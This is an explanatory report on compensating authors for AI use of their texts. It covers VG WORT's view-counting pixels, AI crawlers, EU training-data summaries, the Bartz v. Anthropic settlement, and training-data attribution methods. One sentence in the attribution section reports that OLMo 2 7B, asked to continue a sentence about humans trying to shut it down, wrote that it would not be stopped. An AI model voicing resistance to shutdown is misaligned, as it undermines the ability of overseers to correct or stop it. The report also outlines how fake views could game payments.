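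This distribution rule favours authors whose readers are spread over several moderately successful texts. Two articles with 1,500 views each earn €35.86 between them. One article with 3,000 views earns half as much, and ten articles with 300 views each earn nothing, because even long texts with the required kind of number need 375 views. The caps limit how much an author can gain this way, and the bonuses for very popular texts are small.

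Most marked texts probably earn nothing. According to VG WORT, publishers and authors had marks on 38.9 million texts in 2025, and those texts received 37.4 billion views. That is an average of 961 views per text, well below 1,500, and the typical text must have had far fewer because a few pages usually attract a large share of all readers. Even the whole €60.5 million of levy income would pay for only 3.4 million texts at €17.93 each, or 9% of those with marks, and online texts share that income with books, newspapers and printed journals.

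METIS removes the sampling error found in photocopying surveys, but rarely used works remain a problem. A survey occasionally overpays their authors by chance, while METIS pays them nothing unless the work qualifies through its distribution.

### Missing views and false views

METIS has particular trouble with PDF files. A publisher cannot put a mark inside a PDF or an e-book file, so it has to attach the mark to a link to the file on a web page. If a reader opens the file directly from a search engine, the browser never loads the mark.

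For this reason, the library of Saarland University (SULB) decided not to use the marks on its open-access servers. Its *Information about the VG Wort page tagging system*, an undated page that cites an article from 2010, explains that most requests for the library's documents come straight from search engines, and that the minimum number of views makes payment for academic texts practically impossible. The library also feared that readers would lose access to a document whenever the counting server failed. That objection seems out of date, since VG WORT's current instructions leave the link to the document unchanged. Views that come straight from search engines are still missed, but the lower minimum and the payments for proven distribution should now help some academic authors.

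Counts can also be too high. VG WORT warns publishers that it may deactivate a paywall mark and reject the report if they load the mark before the reader has access to the full text. Without this rule, a publisher could collect triple credit for everyone who saw only a headline and a request to subscribe.

The rules exclude views that an author or publisher generates with a program, but someone has to detect them. A session cookie only prevents repeat counting within a session. A program that used German internet addresses and started a new session each time could look much like a series of readers, unless the counting service had other ways to detect it.

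The flat payment makes cheating less attractive for popular texts. Someone who faked 1,500 views would gain €17.93, or about 1.2 cents per view, but another 21,000 fake views would add only €3.59. A text just below the payment threshold is a much better target. So is a large collection of texts, each with just enough fake views to qualify, and language models have made such texts very cheap to write. VG WORT's form for works without marks requires authors to confirm that they did not create the text solely with AI, but this relies on their honesty. The cap is a stronger safeguard. If authors had a hypothetical €10 million to share, nobody could get more than €10,000, even with a million generated pages.

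### What happens when an AI company's software visits

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and downloads them, for instance for a training corpus. It triggers the pixel only if it requests the image. The page's source code contains the text and the image's address, but the image itself has to be downloaded separately from Kantar's server. A crawler that saves only the source code therefore gets the whole article without sending a request to that server.

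Some crawlers load pages in a full browser because certain sites display their text only after running a script, and these crawlers could trigger the pixel. VG WORT would exclude the view if the crawler ran on a computer outside Germany, but METIS might count a crawler running in Germany as a human reader. The same could happen with an AI agent that operates an ordinary browser for a user in Germany.

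The publisher's own server keeps a better record. It can log each request for a page, with the time, the visitor's network address and the name that the visiting program gives for itself. These are the differences:

| Event | Counting pixel | Publisher's server log |
|---|---|---|
| A person in Germany opens the page | One view per session | A request from a browser |
| A crawler downloads only the source code | Nothing | A request, with the crawler's stated name |
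| A crawler or agent loads the page in a full browser | Possibly a false human view | A request, perhaps hard to tell from a person's |
| A developer gets the page from an existing web archive | Nothing | Nothing beyond the archive's earlier visit |
| A chatbot retrieves the page to answer a question | Nothing, unless it loads the image | A request |
| A chatbot answers from a stored copy or from its training | Nothing | Nothing |

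A log would therefore show a lot of copying that METIS misses, and websites that charge crawlers for each request depend on the same kind of record. But a log is poor evidence of how a text was used after it was downloaded. The developer might discard the text or include it in a corpus used to train several models. One download might also supply a single answer or, if the text is stored, a million. The stated name may show whether a crawler collects text for training or for search, but only if its operator uses separate names and uses them truthfully.

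It also matters who keeps the record. Kantar counts views on its own server and has no stake in any particular article. A publisher keeps its own server log and would earn more if the log showed more requests. A collecting society that paid publishers based on these logs would want to compare them with the AI company's records, but the company would have a reason to report fewer requests if its bill depended on the total. With a fixed fee, the company would have less reason to hide requests, but publishers would still compete with each other for shares.

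### When readers stop opening the page

Chatbots can change METIS payments without triggering a counting pixel. If someone is satisfied with a chatbot's answer and doesn't open the article it draws on, that article loses a view.

If every text lost 30% of its views in this way and the minimum stayed at 1,500, an article with 2,000 views would drop to 1,400 and earn nothing, while one with 20,000 would drop to 14,000 and still qualify. The levy income does not depend on views, so the first article's payment would go to the texts that still qualify. If a fifth of all qualifying texts fell below the minimum, the basic amount for the others would rise from €17.93 to about €22.40.

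Lowering the minimum to 1,050 would fix this only if every page lost readers at the same rate. A page that explains how to remove a wine stain probably loses more readers to chatbots than a personal essay does, and no single minimum can correct for that. The stain page's author might be paid nothing even while chatbots used the page in thousands of answers.

That result may be right for the private-copying levy, which pays for printed and saved copies, because people who never open a page do not print or save it. Using the same count to share out money from AI companies would be perverse, since authors whose pages chatbots replaced most completely would tend to receive the least.

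### Could views stand in for AI use anyway?

A society could still use VG WORT's basic idea. If nobody can observe how much a model drew on a text, the society could assume that widely read texts are also useful to AI systems, and divide the AI money in proportion to how often people view each text.

Human visits are most plausible as a proxy for AI use in retrieval, because a search system may prefer the same well-known pages that people visit. They are a much weaker proxy for use in training. A crawler can download a page with ten readers as easily as one with a million, and a developer may well want the less-read page if it contains a careful technical explanation found nowhere else. Popular texts are quoted and reposted more, so a corpus may contain more copies of them, but developers remove many duplicates before training.

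VG WORT could also check its assumption by comparing its payments with studies of what people copied, and then change its rules. A society that used views as a proxy for AI use would need a similar check, but surveying the public would not work, because chatbot users rarely know which texts the chatbot drew on. The society would need evidence from the AI companies' logs and corpora. If it had good access to those, it might need views only to fill gaps.

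The register of texts may be the most useful part of METIS for AI. To pay an author, a society has to know who wrote a page, and METIS reports link a text's web address and full wording to the names of its authors and publisher. Since December 2025, the automated reporting system has also had fields for the ISBN, ISSN and DOI. These details could help a society match an AI company's list of documents to the people it should pay, although many authors never report texts that fall short of the minimum.

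The marks might also help identify which pages a company copied. A crawler that saves a page's source code normally saves the public code of the VG WORT mark with it, even though it never requests the image. Developers usually strip out such code before training, but a company that kept the original downloads could search them for the marks and list the marked pages it had copied. The search would miss PDFs downloaded directly and reposted articles whose new pages lacked the mark. It would also require the company's cooperation.

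## Could payment follow the list of texts a model was trained on?

A cooperative AI company could give VG WORT an inventory of its training corpus, rather than only searching its old downloads for the society's marks. The inventory would be the closest equivalent in AI training to a record of every photocopy and, unlike a survey, would have no sampling error.

### What a developer could report

The simplest inventory would name every text in the corpus. To pay in proportion to use, a society would also need some numbers for each text or source:

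- its length in tokens
- how many times the model went through it in training, known as the number of passes
- how many duplicates the developer removed
- the sampling weight, meaning how heavily the developer drew on that source for its size

These numbers can change a text's share of the training a lot. Developers often repeat sources they consider good and use only part of the rest. If a model goes through a novel four times and an average web page once, the novel accounts for four times as much of the training as its length suggests. If the developer uses only a fifth of a huge web collection, the model isn't trained on four out of five of its pages, although a list of downloaded files would include them all.

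Duplicates can lead a collecting society to pay the wrong person. An essay may appear on its author's website and on 50 others that reposted it. The software that removes duplicates may keep any one of these copies, so the inventory could credit the essay to a site that reposted it. The society would need the list of removed copies to notice the error.

Even a text's length depends on how it is measured. Developers split text into tokens in different ways, so two companies can report different lengths for the same novel, and many systems use more tokens for a sentence in Finnish than for its English translation. Counting characters, as VG WORT does for its minimum length, would at least give every company the same figure for the same text.

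### From files to authors

To pay people from an inventory of files, a collecting society would first have to work out whom to pay for each file. *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the American lawsuit over pirated books that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion, shows how much work this involves. Anthropic had downloaded about 7 million files from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. According to Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Search Tips for Works List Lookup*, the company gave these files to the authors' lawyers, who used them to list the eligible books. The lawyers searched each file and its accompanying data for ISBNs or Amazon's equivalent numbers, then consulted US Copyright Office records and commercial book databases, and checked some entries by hand.

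The finished list has 482,460 works, or one for every 14 or 15 files. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025), the lawyers removed duplicates, foreign editions, books that lacked an ISBN or Amazon number, and books not registered with the Copyright Office in time. Registration matters because American law lets the owners of registered works claim damages without proving a loss. A collecting society could waive this requirement, but it would then lose the register's information about who owns each book.

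The records sometimes disagreed even for these well-documented books. A single work can have several ISBNs, and a later edition of a textbook may have additional authors. The public lookup tool listed some audiobook narrators, who usually have no claim to the money, because the databases had mixed in audiobook numbers. The lawyers identified each work by its copyright registration number to avoid counting it twice.

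The settlement's administrator then had to find the owners. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the administrator collected contact details from more than 170 publishers, several writers' organisations and commercial data sources, and wrote to 594,945 possible rightsholders. Its estimated expenses are about $15 million, or $31 per listed work, which also covers publicity and handling claims.

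Web pages are harder to match because they have no ISBN, and the software that removes menus may also remove the author's name. The domain name still identifies the site. Stratton (2025), in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, reports that 15 news groups account for about 10% of the web addresses in OpenWebText and 12% in OpenWebText2, two older training collections. (Stratton is a former lawyer for the American publishers' association and argues for licensing.) A society could credit such groups by domain and leave them to pay their journalists. But the domain name isn't enough for a forum post under a pseudonym or an essay on a site its author doesn't own.

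### What developers have to disclose

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Developers name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources in general terms. For text collected from the web, they list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content taken. Small companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains.

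The form leaves out almost everything a society would need to divide money. Developers choose one of three very broad ranges for the total amount of text, and they need not give the exact mix of sources or identify individual works. The Commission reasons that the Act calls only for a summary and protects trade secrets.

Developers list only the main part of each web address in the summary, such as example.com. A journalist can therefore learn that a developer used a newspaper's website, but not which articles it took or how often it trained the model on them. A writer with a small blog may not find its domain listed, and all the blogs hosted under one platform's domain can appear as a single entry. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used an unlisted domain, but this is voluntary. Developers do not have to include texts that a chatbot retrieves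 to answer a question, unless they also use those texts to train the model.

The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*. The Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the developer used a particular work.

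Many developers have not provided even this much. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin (AIAL) grades the summaries for transparency and usefulness. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* covers the 39 it had found when enforcement began, which mostly got a C for transparency and a C or D for usefulness. By early December 2026 AIAL had found 80 summaries, and its preliminary analysis listed another 46 models without one. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives top marks to the French company Pleias and high marks to the publicly backed Swiss AI Initiative. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

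A society could still use a public summary to check a private inventory. If the summary names a newspaper's domain but the inventory contains nothing from that newspaper, the society could ask the company to explain why. The society would need a contract, a new law or a court case to get the inventory. The authors' lawyers in *Bartz* got the 7 million files only because they had sued.

### Three ways to divide $1 billion

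Suppose that a society has the inventory of a 15-trillion-token corpus and $1 billion to divide. It could pay each text according to its share of the tokens. A novel of 130,000 tokens, or roughly 100,000 English words, would earn:

130,000 ÷ 15,000,000,000,000 × $1,000,000,000 = $8.67

If the author and publisher split the $8.67 equally, each gets about $4.33 before the society deducts its costs. ALCS would hold back the author's share because it is below the £10 minimum. Finding the owners at the *Bartz* administrator's cost per work would take more than three times the full $8.67.

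The society could instead pay the same amount for every work, but it would have to decide what counts as a work. If the corpus consists of 10 billion documents averaging 1,500 tokens, and each counts as one work, each earns 10 cents. The novel would also earn 10 cents, but its author could collect $4 by publishing its 40 chapters as separate pages.

Paying per token removes the incentive to split a text but creates an incentive to pad it. Neither rule pays more for careful reporting than for machine-written filler of the same length. A million generated pages of 1,500 tokens each would earn $100,000 under either rule if they passed the developer's filters. A cap on what one person can receive, such as VG WORT's, would limit such payouts.

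The third possibility is to divide the money among categories first and pay per token within each. If books make up 2% of the tokens but receive 20% of the money, the payment per token for books is ten times the average.

| Rule | Novel, 130,000 tokens | Web page, 1,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pay per document | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Pay per token | $8.67 | $0.10 |
| 20% of the money for books, then pay per token | $86.67 | $0.08 |

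The novelist's payment now depends mostly on the 20%, which no inventory can supply. The inventory shows how much of the corpus is books, but not how much more a page of a book is worth than a page of a forum. Kopinor's member organisations negotiate such questions and go to arbitration if they can't agree.

The $8.67 also depends on counting every token in the corpus, including those from works out of copyright and from people who will never claim payment. If the society paid out the whole $1 billion on only the tenth of the corpus it was entitled to license, the novel would earn $86.67 under the plain token rule as well. But an AI company would presumably offer less for a tenth of the corpus than for all of it, so the fee might shrink along with the number of people sharing it.

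The payment can also depend on how many times the model was trained on each text. If the 15 trillion counts every token processed in training, including repeats, and the model was trained on the novel four times, the payment rises to $34.67.

### A flat sum for pirated books

The $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement pays the same amount for each work on its list, so a short children's book earns as much as a thousand-page history. Dividing the total by 482,460 works gives $3,109 per work before costs, which the court rounds to about $3,000.

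Under the token rule, a 130,000-token novel would earn $3,000 only if the pool were $346 billion. If every listed book were as long as that novel, together they would make up only 0.4% of a 15-trillion-token corpus and would share $4.2 million of the $1 billion pool.

By 16 April 2026, rightsholders had claimed 91.3% of the listed works. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July and cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.56 million, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The lawyers had asked for $187.5 million. Some law firms have appealed, but only over the fees, as reported in Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026).

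The first instalment is $2,203.56 per work, according to *Next Steps in Bartz v Anthropic Settlement* (2026) by TAA, the American association of textbook and academic authors. This is about 70% of the total because Anthropic still owed $450 million plus interest, so the full payment should be about $3,150 per work. That is slightly more than $3,109, even though costs come out of the fund, probably because only claimed works share the money.

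The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, gave the week of 23 November 2026 as the expected date for the first payments. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* that authors began to receive them that week. Anthropic had until September 2027 to pay the rest. Its stock market listing has brought that deadline forward to within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

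Even a perfect list of works would not settle who should be paid for each one, or how much. Authors and publishers can accept an equal split, which gives a novelist about $1,102 of the first instalment, or claim the percentages in their contracts. Textbooks have no default split, and TAA reports that some textbook publishers are claiming 85% to 100%. If the two sides can't agree, a special master appointed by the court decides, without appeal, and payment for the work is delayed. Someone with a story in an anthology will probably get nothing, because the publisher's registration usually covers only the collection as a whole. A translator who worked for a flat fee also gets nothing.

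The $3,000 is a payment to settle claims over past downloading and copying, up to 25 August 2025, so it is not the market price of a book for AI training. According to AP (2026), the judge ruled for Anthropic on training but found that the company had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate sites. The settlement gives Anthropic no licence for the future and requires it to destroy the pirated files. Authors can still sue over what its models write.

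It is unclear whether the money relates to any commercially released model. AP writes that Anthropic used the pirated copies to train Claude, but Anthropic told the court that it had used nothing from the two collections to train any model it had released commercially.

The amount also reflects what Anthropic could have lost at trial. American law sets ordinary damages of at least $750 per infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the whole list, that comes to between $362 million and $72 billion. A company negotiating a licence in advance faces no such threat. If other courts agree that training on lawfully bought books is fair use, the company can buy one copy of a novel for perhaps $20 and train on it. A publisher asking $3,000 for permission would then have to offer something more, such as clean files or legal certainty in other countries.

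### Training with and without a class of texts

Experiments could provide some evidence for the share each category of text should receive. For example, researchers can train one model on a corpus that includes newspapers and another on a corpus without them, keeping everything else as similar as possible. The difference in the models' scores on the same tests estimates what newspapers contributed as a group, which is much easier to measure than the influence of a single article.

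For Norway's Mímir project, Javier de la Rosa and colleagues compared models trained on Norwegian text with and without material controlled by publishers (*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, 2024). Adding books and newspapers together tended to improve performance across a range of tasks, but adding fiction seemed to make it worse. The researchers suggested that such experiments could inform a compensation scheme for authors.

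The result is not enough to justify paying novelists nothing, or even charging them. Tests of factual knowledge or summarising may favour a newspaper's style, while a model trained on fiction would probably be more useful to someone who wants a bedtime story. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* by Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2023), an earlier American-led study, trained 28 models and found that varied sources such as books and web pages were broadly useful. It did not examine how to divide money between novelists and journalists, but its finding is a reason not to rely on one experiment in one language.

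In a later experiment, *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Dongyang Fan and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without pages from websites that refuse AI crawlers. The models had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Leaving out those pages made almost no difference to general knowledge, but excluding the major publishers lowered performance in specialised fields such as biomedical research.

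The excluded pages may have taught the other models something despite the near-zero result for general knowledge. If two newspapers report the same election, a model trained on only one of them can still learn who won. A rule that pays each newspaper only for how much worse the model would be without it would pay both nothing, even though removing both might make the model much worse.

The same overlap affects whole categories. Suppose that adding newspapers to a basic corpus raises a test score by 4 points, adding books raises it by 2, and adding both raises it by 5. If payment follows what each category adds to the basic corpus, newspapers should get 67% of the money. If it follows how much the score falls when researchers remove each category from the full corpus, the same results put newspapers at 3 points and books at 1, so newspapers should get 75%.

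Training a model on every combination of categories would show these overlaps, but two categories need four models and ten would need 1,024. A society could keep the cost down by testing a few broad groups on small models, though small models may not show what a large one gains from the same texts. It would also have to agree on the tests before anyone saw the results. Publishers of novels would want the tests to include plenty of storytelling, and newspapers would want current affairs, since each extra point could be worth millions.

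## Can researchers tell which texts influenced an answer?

In principle, researchers can test the influence of a single text, just as they can for a category of texts, by training a model with and without it. If leaving one novel out of the corpus makes a particular answer much less likely, the novel influenced that answer. This method, called leave-one-out retraining, is the ideal in training-data attribution, the field that tries to trace a model's output to its training texts.

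For a large corpus, the cost is prohibitive. If one training run cost $10 million, leaving out each of 10 billion documents in turn would cost $100 quadrillion. Comparing one run that includes a text with one that leaves it out would not be enough either, because the parameters start out random and the texts arrive in random order. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) warn in *f-INE* that the same text can look critical in one run and irrelevant in the next. Two models trained on an identical corpus will differ slightly, and that difference may well be larger than the effect of one novel. To measure the novel's effect, the developer would have to train many models with it and many without it, then average the results.

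Researchers therefore try to predict the results of leave-one-out retraining. Their prediction for each pair of training text and answer is called an attribution score. Many methods calculate this score with an influence function, an idea from 1970s statistics. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted influence functions to neural networks in 2017, and Roger Grosse and colleagues first applied them to large language models in 2023 (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, *Under the Influence*, 2026).

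### From retraining to a formula

A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. If the model gave the correct next token a probability *p*, the loss for that token is −log *p*, which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as *p* shrinks. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens. Training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to minimize the average loss *R* over all *n* training texts.

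The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. At the best parameters, θ*, every number in the gradient of *R* is zero, because no small change can lower the loss.

Now the developer gives one training text, *z*, a little extra weight ε. The quantity to minimise becomes

*R*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ)

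where *L*(*z*, θ) is the loss on that text. The best parameters shift by a small step, Δ. Over this step the gradient of *R* changes by about *H*Δ, where *H*, the Hessian, is a table of how fast the slope for each parameter changes as any parameter moves. At the new best point the total gradient must again be zero, so, ignoring very small terms,

*H*Δ + ε*g*<sub>z</sub> ≈ 0, and therefore Δ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹*g*<sub>z</sub>

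Here *g*<sub>z</sub> is the gradient of the loss on the training text, and *H*⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. Every text has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so removing *z* means setting ε to −1/*n*. (*DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) gives the same derivation.) Multiplying the resulting step by *g*<sub>a</sub>, the gradient of the loss on the answer, gives the influence function:

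change in the answer's loss ≈ (1/*n*) × *g*<sub>a</sub>ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*<sub>z</sub>

If the result is positive, removing the text would make the answer less likely, so the text supported the answer. If the result is negative, removing the text would make the answer more likely. Researchers usually drop the 1/*n*, which is the same for every text.

The gradient on the training text describes how that text would change the parameters, and the gradient on the answer describes which parameters the answer depends on. If the two involve different parameters, the score is close to zero. The inverse Hessian accounts for how easily the parameters move. A model learns English word order from millions of texts, so one text barely shifts the parameters responsible. Very few texts mention an obscure village, so one of them can shift the relevant parameters much further.

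A model with a single parameter, θ, shows how good the approximation is. Its training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss on each is half the squared distance from θ. Training sets θ to the average, 4. The curvature *H* is 1, and the gradient on the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will move θ by −6/4, to 2.5. Retraining without the 10 moves θ to 2, so the predicted shift is 75% of the real one. With 100 numbers instead of four, it would be 99%.

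### Why large networks break the rules

The derivation assumes that the loss forms a smooth bowl with the trained model at the bottom. In *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri (2025) state formally that the loss must be twice differentiable and strongly convex. But a neural network's loss has flat stretches and places that curve downwards, and developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum. In a flat direction the curvature is zero, so the inverse Hessian does not exist.

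Researchers usually fix this by replacing the Hessian with a better-behaved approximation and adding a small constant to the curvature in every direction, a step called damping. This makes the calculation possible, but Sindlinger and colleagues point out that these changes move the result away from the leave-one-out effect it should predict. The formula also uses only the finished parameters, so it doesn't account for when the model saw a text.

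The Hessian is also too large to compute in full. For GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, it would have about 15 quadrillion entries. Researchers have to approximate it, typically by treating each layer of the network separately. EK-FAC, the method Grosse and colleagues used, is quite accurate but has to recompute the training gradients for each new batch of answers.

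### Shrinking the gradients

Computing the training gradients once and storing them would avoid that repetition, but each gradient is as large as the model. According to *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026), the gradient for one training text takes up 162 megabytes for GPT-2 and 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. The larger model's gradients for 10 billion texts would take up 160 billion gigabytes.

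TRAK, published in 2023, multiplies each gradient by a table of random numbers, which turns it into a much shorter list. Gradients that pointed in similar directions still tend to do so after this step, so their products remain roughly correct. But the table can take up more memory than the model, and Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri note that applying it takes more computation than calculating the gradient.

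LoGra avoids the huge table by using two small random tables instead. The gradient for one layer is a grid of numbers, and one table shrinks its rows while the other shrinks its columns. For a large layer in GPT-2 small, the grid is 3,072 by 768, or about 2.4 million numbers. Shrinking each side by a factor of eight leaves 384 by 96, or 36,864 numbers.

LoRIF (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the result again. Much of such a grid repeats the same pattern, so multiplying one column of numbers by one row can reproduce part of it. LoRIF can therefore start with a larger grid, say 768 by 192, and store 768 + 192 = 960 numbers instead of 147,456. Storing more column-and-row pairs keeps more detail. LoRIF also stores only the main directions of the curvature, because the full curvature table for a large grid would not fit in memory.

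Heo and colleagues go further and keep only the sign of each compressed number, plus or minus, along with a common scale for each part of the network. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this cuts the storage per text from 62 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes. GPT-2 was the only model they could retrain to check the method. For larger models, they measured how closely its results matched those of EK-FAC, which is itself an approximation.

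### A text can matter without looking like the answer

A text can influence an answer without resembling it, or resemble it without having influenced it. Many people would look for an answer's sources by searching for similar texts, which takes much less computation than measuring influence.

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) asked the open model OLMo 2 7B to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational. Its proof had the right structure but faulty algebra. The highest-scoring training texts were proofs about the square root and cube root of 3, whose structure the model seems to have imitated. A text can also teach behaviour that applies across unrelated subjects. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) examined which training examples counted as close to one another. They found that examples of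 refusing a dangerous request sometimes appeared beside examples of stating the model's knowledge cutoff date.

An answer can also resemble a text that did not influence it. It can match a newspaper report because the model learned the facts from another newspaper, or from the press release both papers used. Dagli and colleagues tested this by planting copies of mathematics problems in the training texts of a small model. AirRep, which compares encoded versions of texts, found the planted copy for 90% of the problems the model had memorised, but also for 94% of those it had not, so it detected copies whether or not they had any effect. LoGra found 62% of the copies, against about 1% by chance.

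The choice of method can almost completely change how texts are ranked by influence. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on text embeddings, the numerical summaries that search software uses to compare meanings. Two societies using these different methods could credit quite different authors for the same answer.

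Reading the top-ranked text does not settle whether it influenced the answer. When Dagli and colleagues had OLMo 2 7B complete a sentence about humans trying to shut it down, the model wrote that it would not be stopped. The method ranked legal advice for federal contractors during a government shutdown highest. That document may have affected the choice of words, or the score may be wrong. Li and colleagues had an AI judge compare answers from Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, with the top-ranked text for each answer. The judge rated the text completely irrelevant for 16% of answers. Some of those texts may still have influenced the answers, but only retraining the model could show this.

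Music has the same problem. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, argue that a shared rhythm or harmony cannot prove that a generator used a particular track, since other tracks may have it too. They consider influence estimates too unreliable for royalties, and prefer to record which tracks the system received as inputs. (Most of them work for a company that makes such a system.)

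### How to test a score

Researchers often measure the accuracy of an attribution method with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They draw random subsets of the corpus, often half of it each time, and train new models on each subset. They then add up the attribution scores of the texts in each subset to predict how well its models will do on a given passage. The LDS is the correlation between the predicted ranking of the subsets and the real one. A perfect method would score 1, and guessing would average 0.

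Li and colleagues trained 500 GPT-2 small models on Wikipedia articles. They took 100 random halves of a collection of 232,585 passages, each 512 tokens long, and trained five models on each half. They used another 487 passages in place of answers.

| Method | Storage for gradients | Time for 487 passages | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | None; recomputes them | 20 hours | 0.39 |
| LoRIF, most detailed | 511 GiB | 287 seconds | 0.34 |
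| LoGra, most detailed | 575 GiB | 211 seconds | 0.31 |
| LoGra, medium | 144 GiB | 56 seconds | 0.21 |
| LoRIF, medium | 17 GiB | 26 seconds | 0.21 |
| Similarity of the model's internal states | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds | 0.01 |

(A GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte.) The scores contain information, and compression loses some of it. Comparing the model's internal states, which measures resemblance, was fast but practically useless here.

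Researchers can also test a ranking by deleting the highest-scoring texts and training the model again. Li and colleagues did this for ten passages and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Perplexity rose by 13.1 points on average when they deleted the quarter of the corpus that LoRIF ranked highest. It fell by 4.2 points when they deleted the lowest-ranked quarter, even though the model had fewer texts to learn from. A random ranking would not produce this difference.

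Retraining is too expensive for the largest models, so researchers often use a tail-patch test instead. They train the finished model for one more step on the highest-scoring texts and see whether the answer becomes more likely. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses this test and checks it against full retraining. On GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues found that the test mostly agreed with the LDS. But the test measures the effect of training on a text once more at the end, which may be small if the model has already absorbed the text.

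Finally, researchers can teach a model a known fact and check whether the texts that stated it receive high scores. This test comes closest to what an author would want to know, although a model does not always learn a fact from the texts that state it.

### Removing one text at a time

Li and colleagues also ran a small version of the leave-one-out experiment. They trained GPT-2 small once on 1,024 of the Wikipedia passages and 50 more times, each time leaving out a different passage chosen at random. They repeated these 51 runs with 50 different random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

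For each of the 487 test passages, the researchers ranked the 50 removals by measured effect and by predicted effect. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGra. If the effects roughly follow a bell curve, LoRIF would put two removals in the right order about 64% of the time and LoGra about 62%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

That is better than chance but far from measuring each author's contribution, and the experiment was easier than the real task in two ways. Averaging over 50 seeds removed much of the noise from both the measured effects and the scores, whereas a commercial model's answers come from a single training run. Each text was also one of only 1,024. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, a text's share is about 10 million times smaller, so its effect would usually be far harder to separate from chance. *From Reweighting to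 Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the real effects of changing a language model's training data.

### Tracing grammar and facts

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether high-scoring texts contain what the model needed to learn. They chose a grammatical pattern or a fact, then trained one model on all the texts and another without the sentences containing it. If only the first model got the pattern or fact right, that model had presumably learned it from the removed sentences. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern or fact. The models were of the GPT-2 type and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens.

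With the best method, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked texts contained the right pattern for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% did for sentences like "The boy hurt himself". BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by shared words and gives rare words more weight, scored 100% on the second pattern. Many of the texts counted as misses were still useful to the model. For example, it can also learn which pronoun goes with "boy" from a sentence about a boy who hurt his knee.

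These figures slightly overstate how well the methods would work on ordinary chatbot answers. The researchers ranked sentences by how much more they supported the correct version than a wrong one, such as "The boy hurt herself". Ordinary answers have no matching wrong version, and for two of the four patterns, the methods could not find the right sentences from the correct version alone.

Facts were harder to trace. In a general corpus, at best 35% of the top ten sentences named both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. In Wikipedia, the best result was 26%. Both are far better than drawing sentences at random from a pool of 5 million. But one of the better methods, applied to the Wikipedia model, mostly returned sentences that named only one half. Some were fragments, such as a city and a date, which scored high partly because the calculation gives very short texts extra weight.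 Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to unfair compensation.

Some facts may have no identifiable source. Of the facts that its corpus supported, the Wikipedia model got about 660 right. After the researchers removed the sentences that named both halves of a fact, and many that named only one, a newly trained model still got about 400 of those 660 right. Its correct answers presumably came from related facts, remaining mentions and good guesses.

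### What repetition does to the scores

In a commercial corpus, thousands of texts may state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues studied the effect of such repetition in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts that it could not have learned anywhere else. One kind of invented fact was that a made-up function always returns a certain value. For a fact stated in *N* texts, they counted how many of those texts were among the *N* highest-scoring ones.

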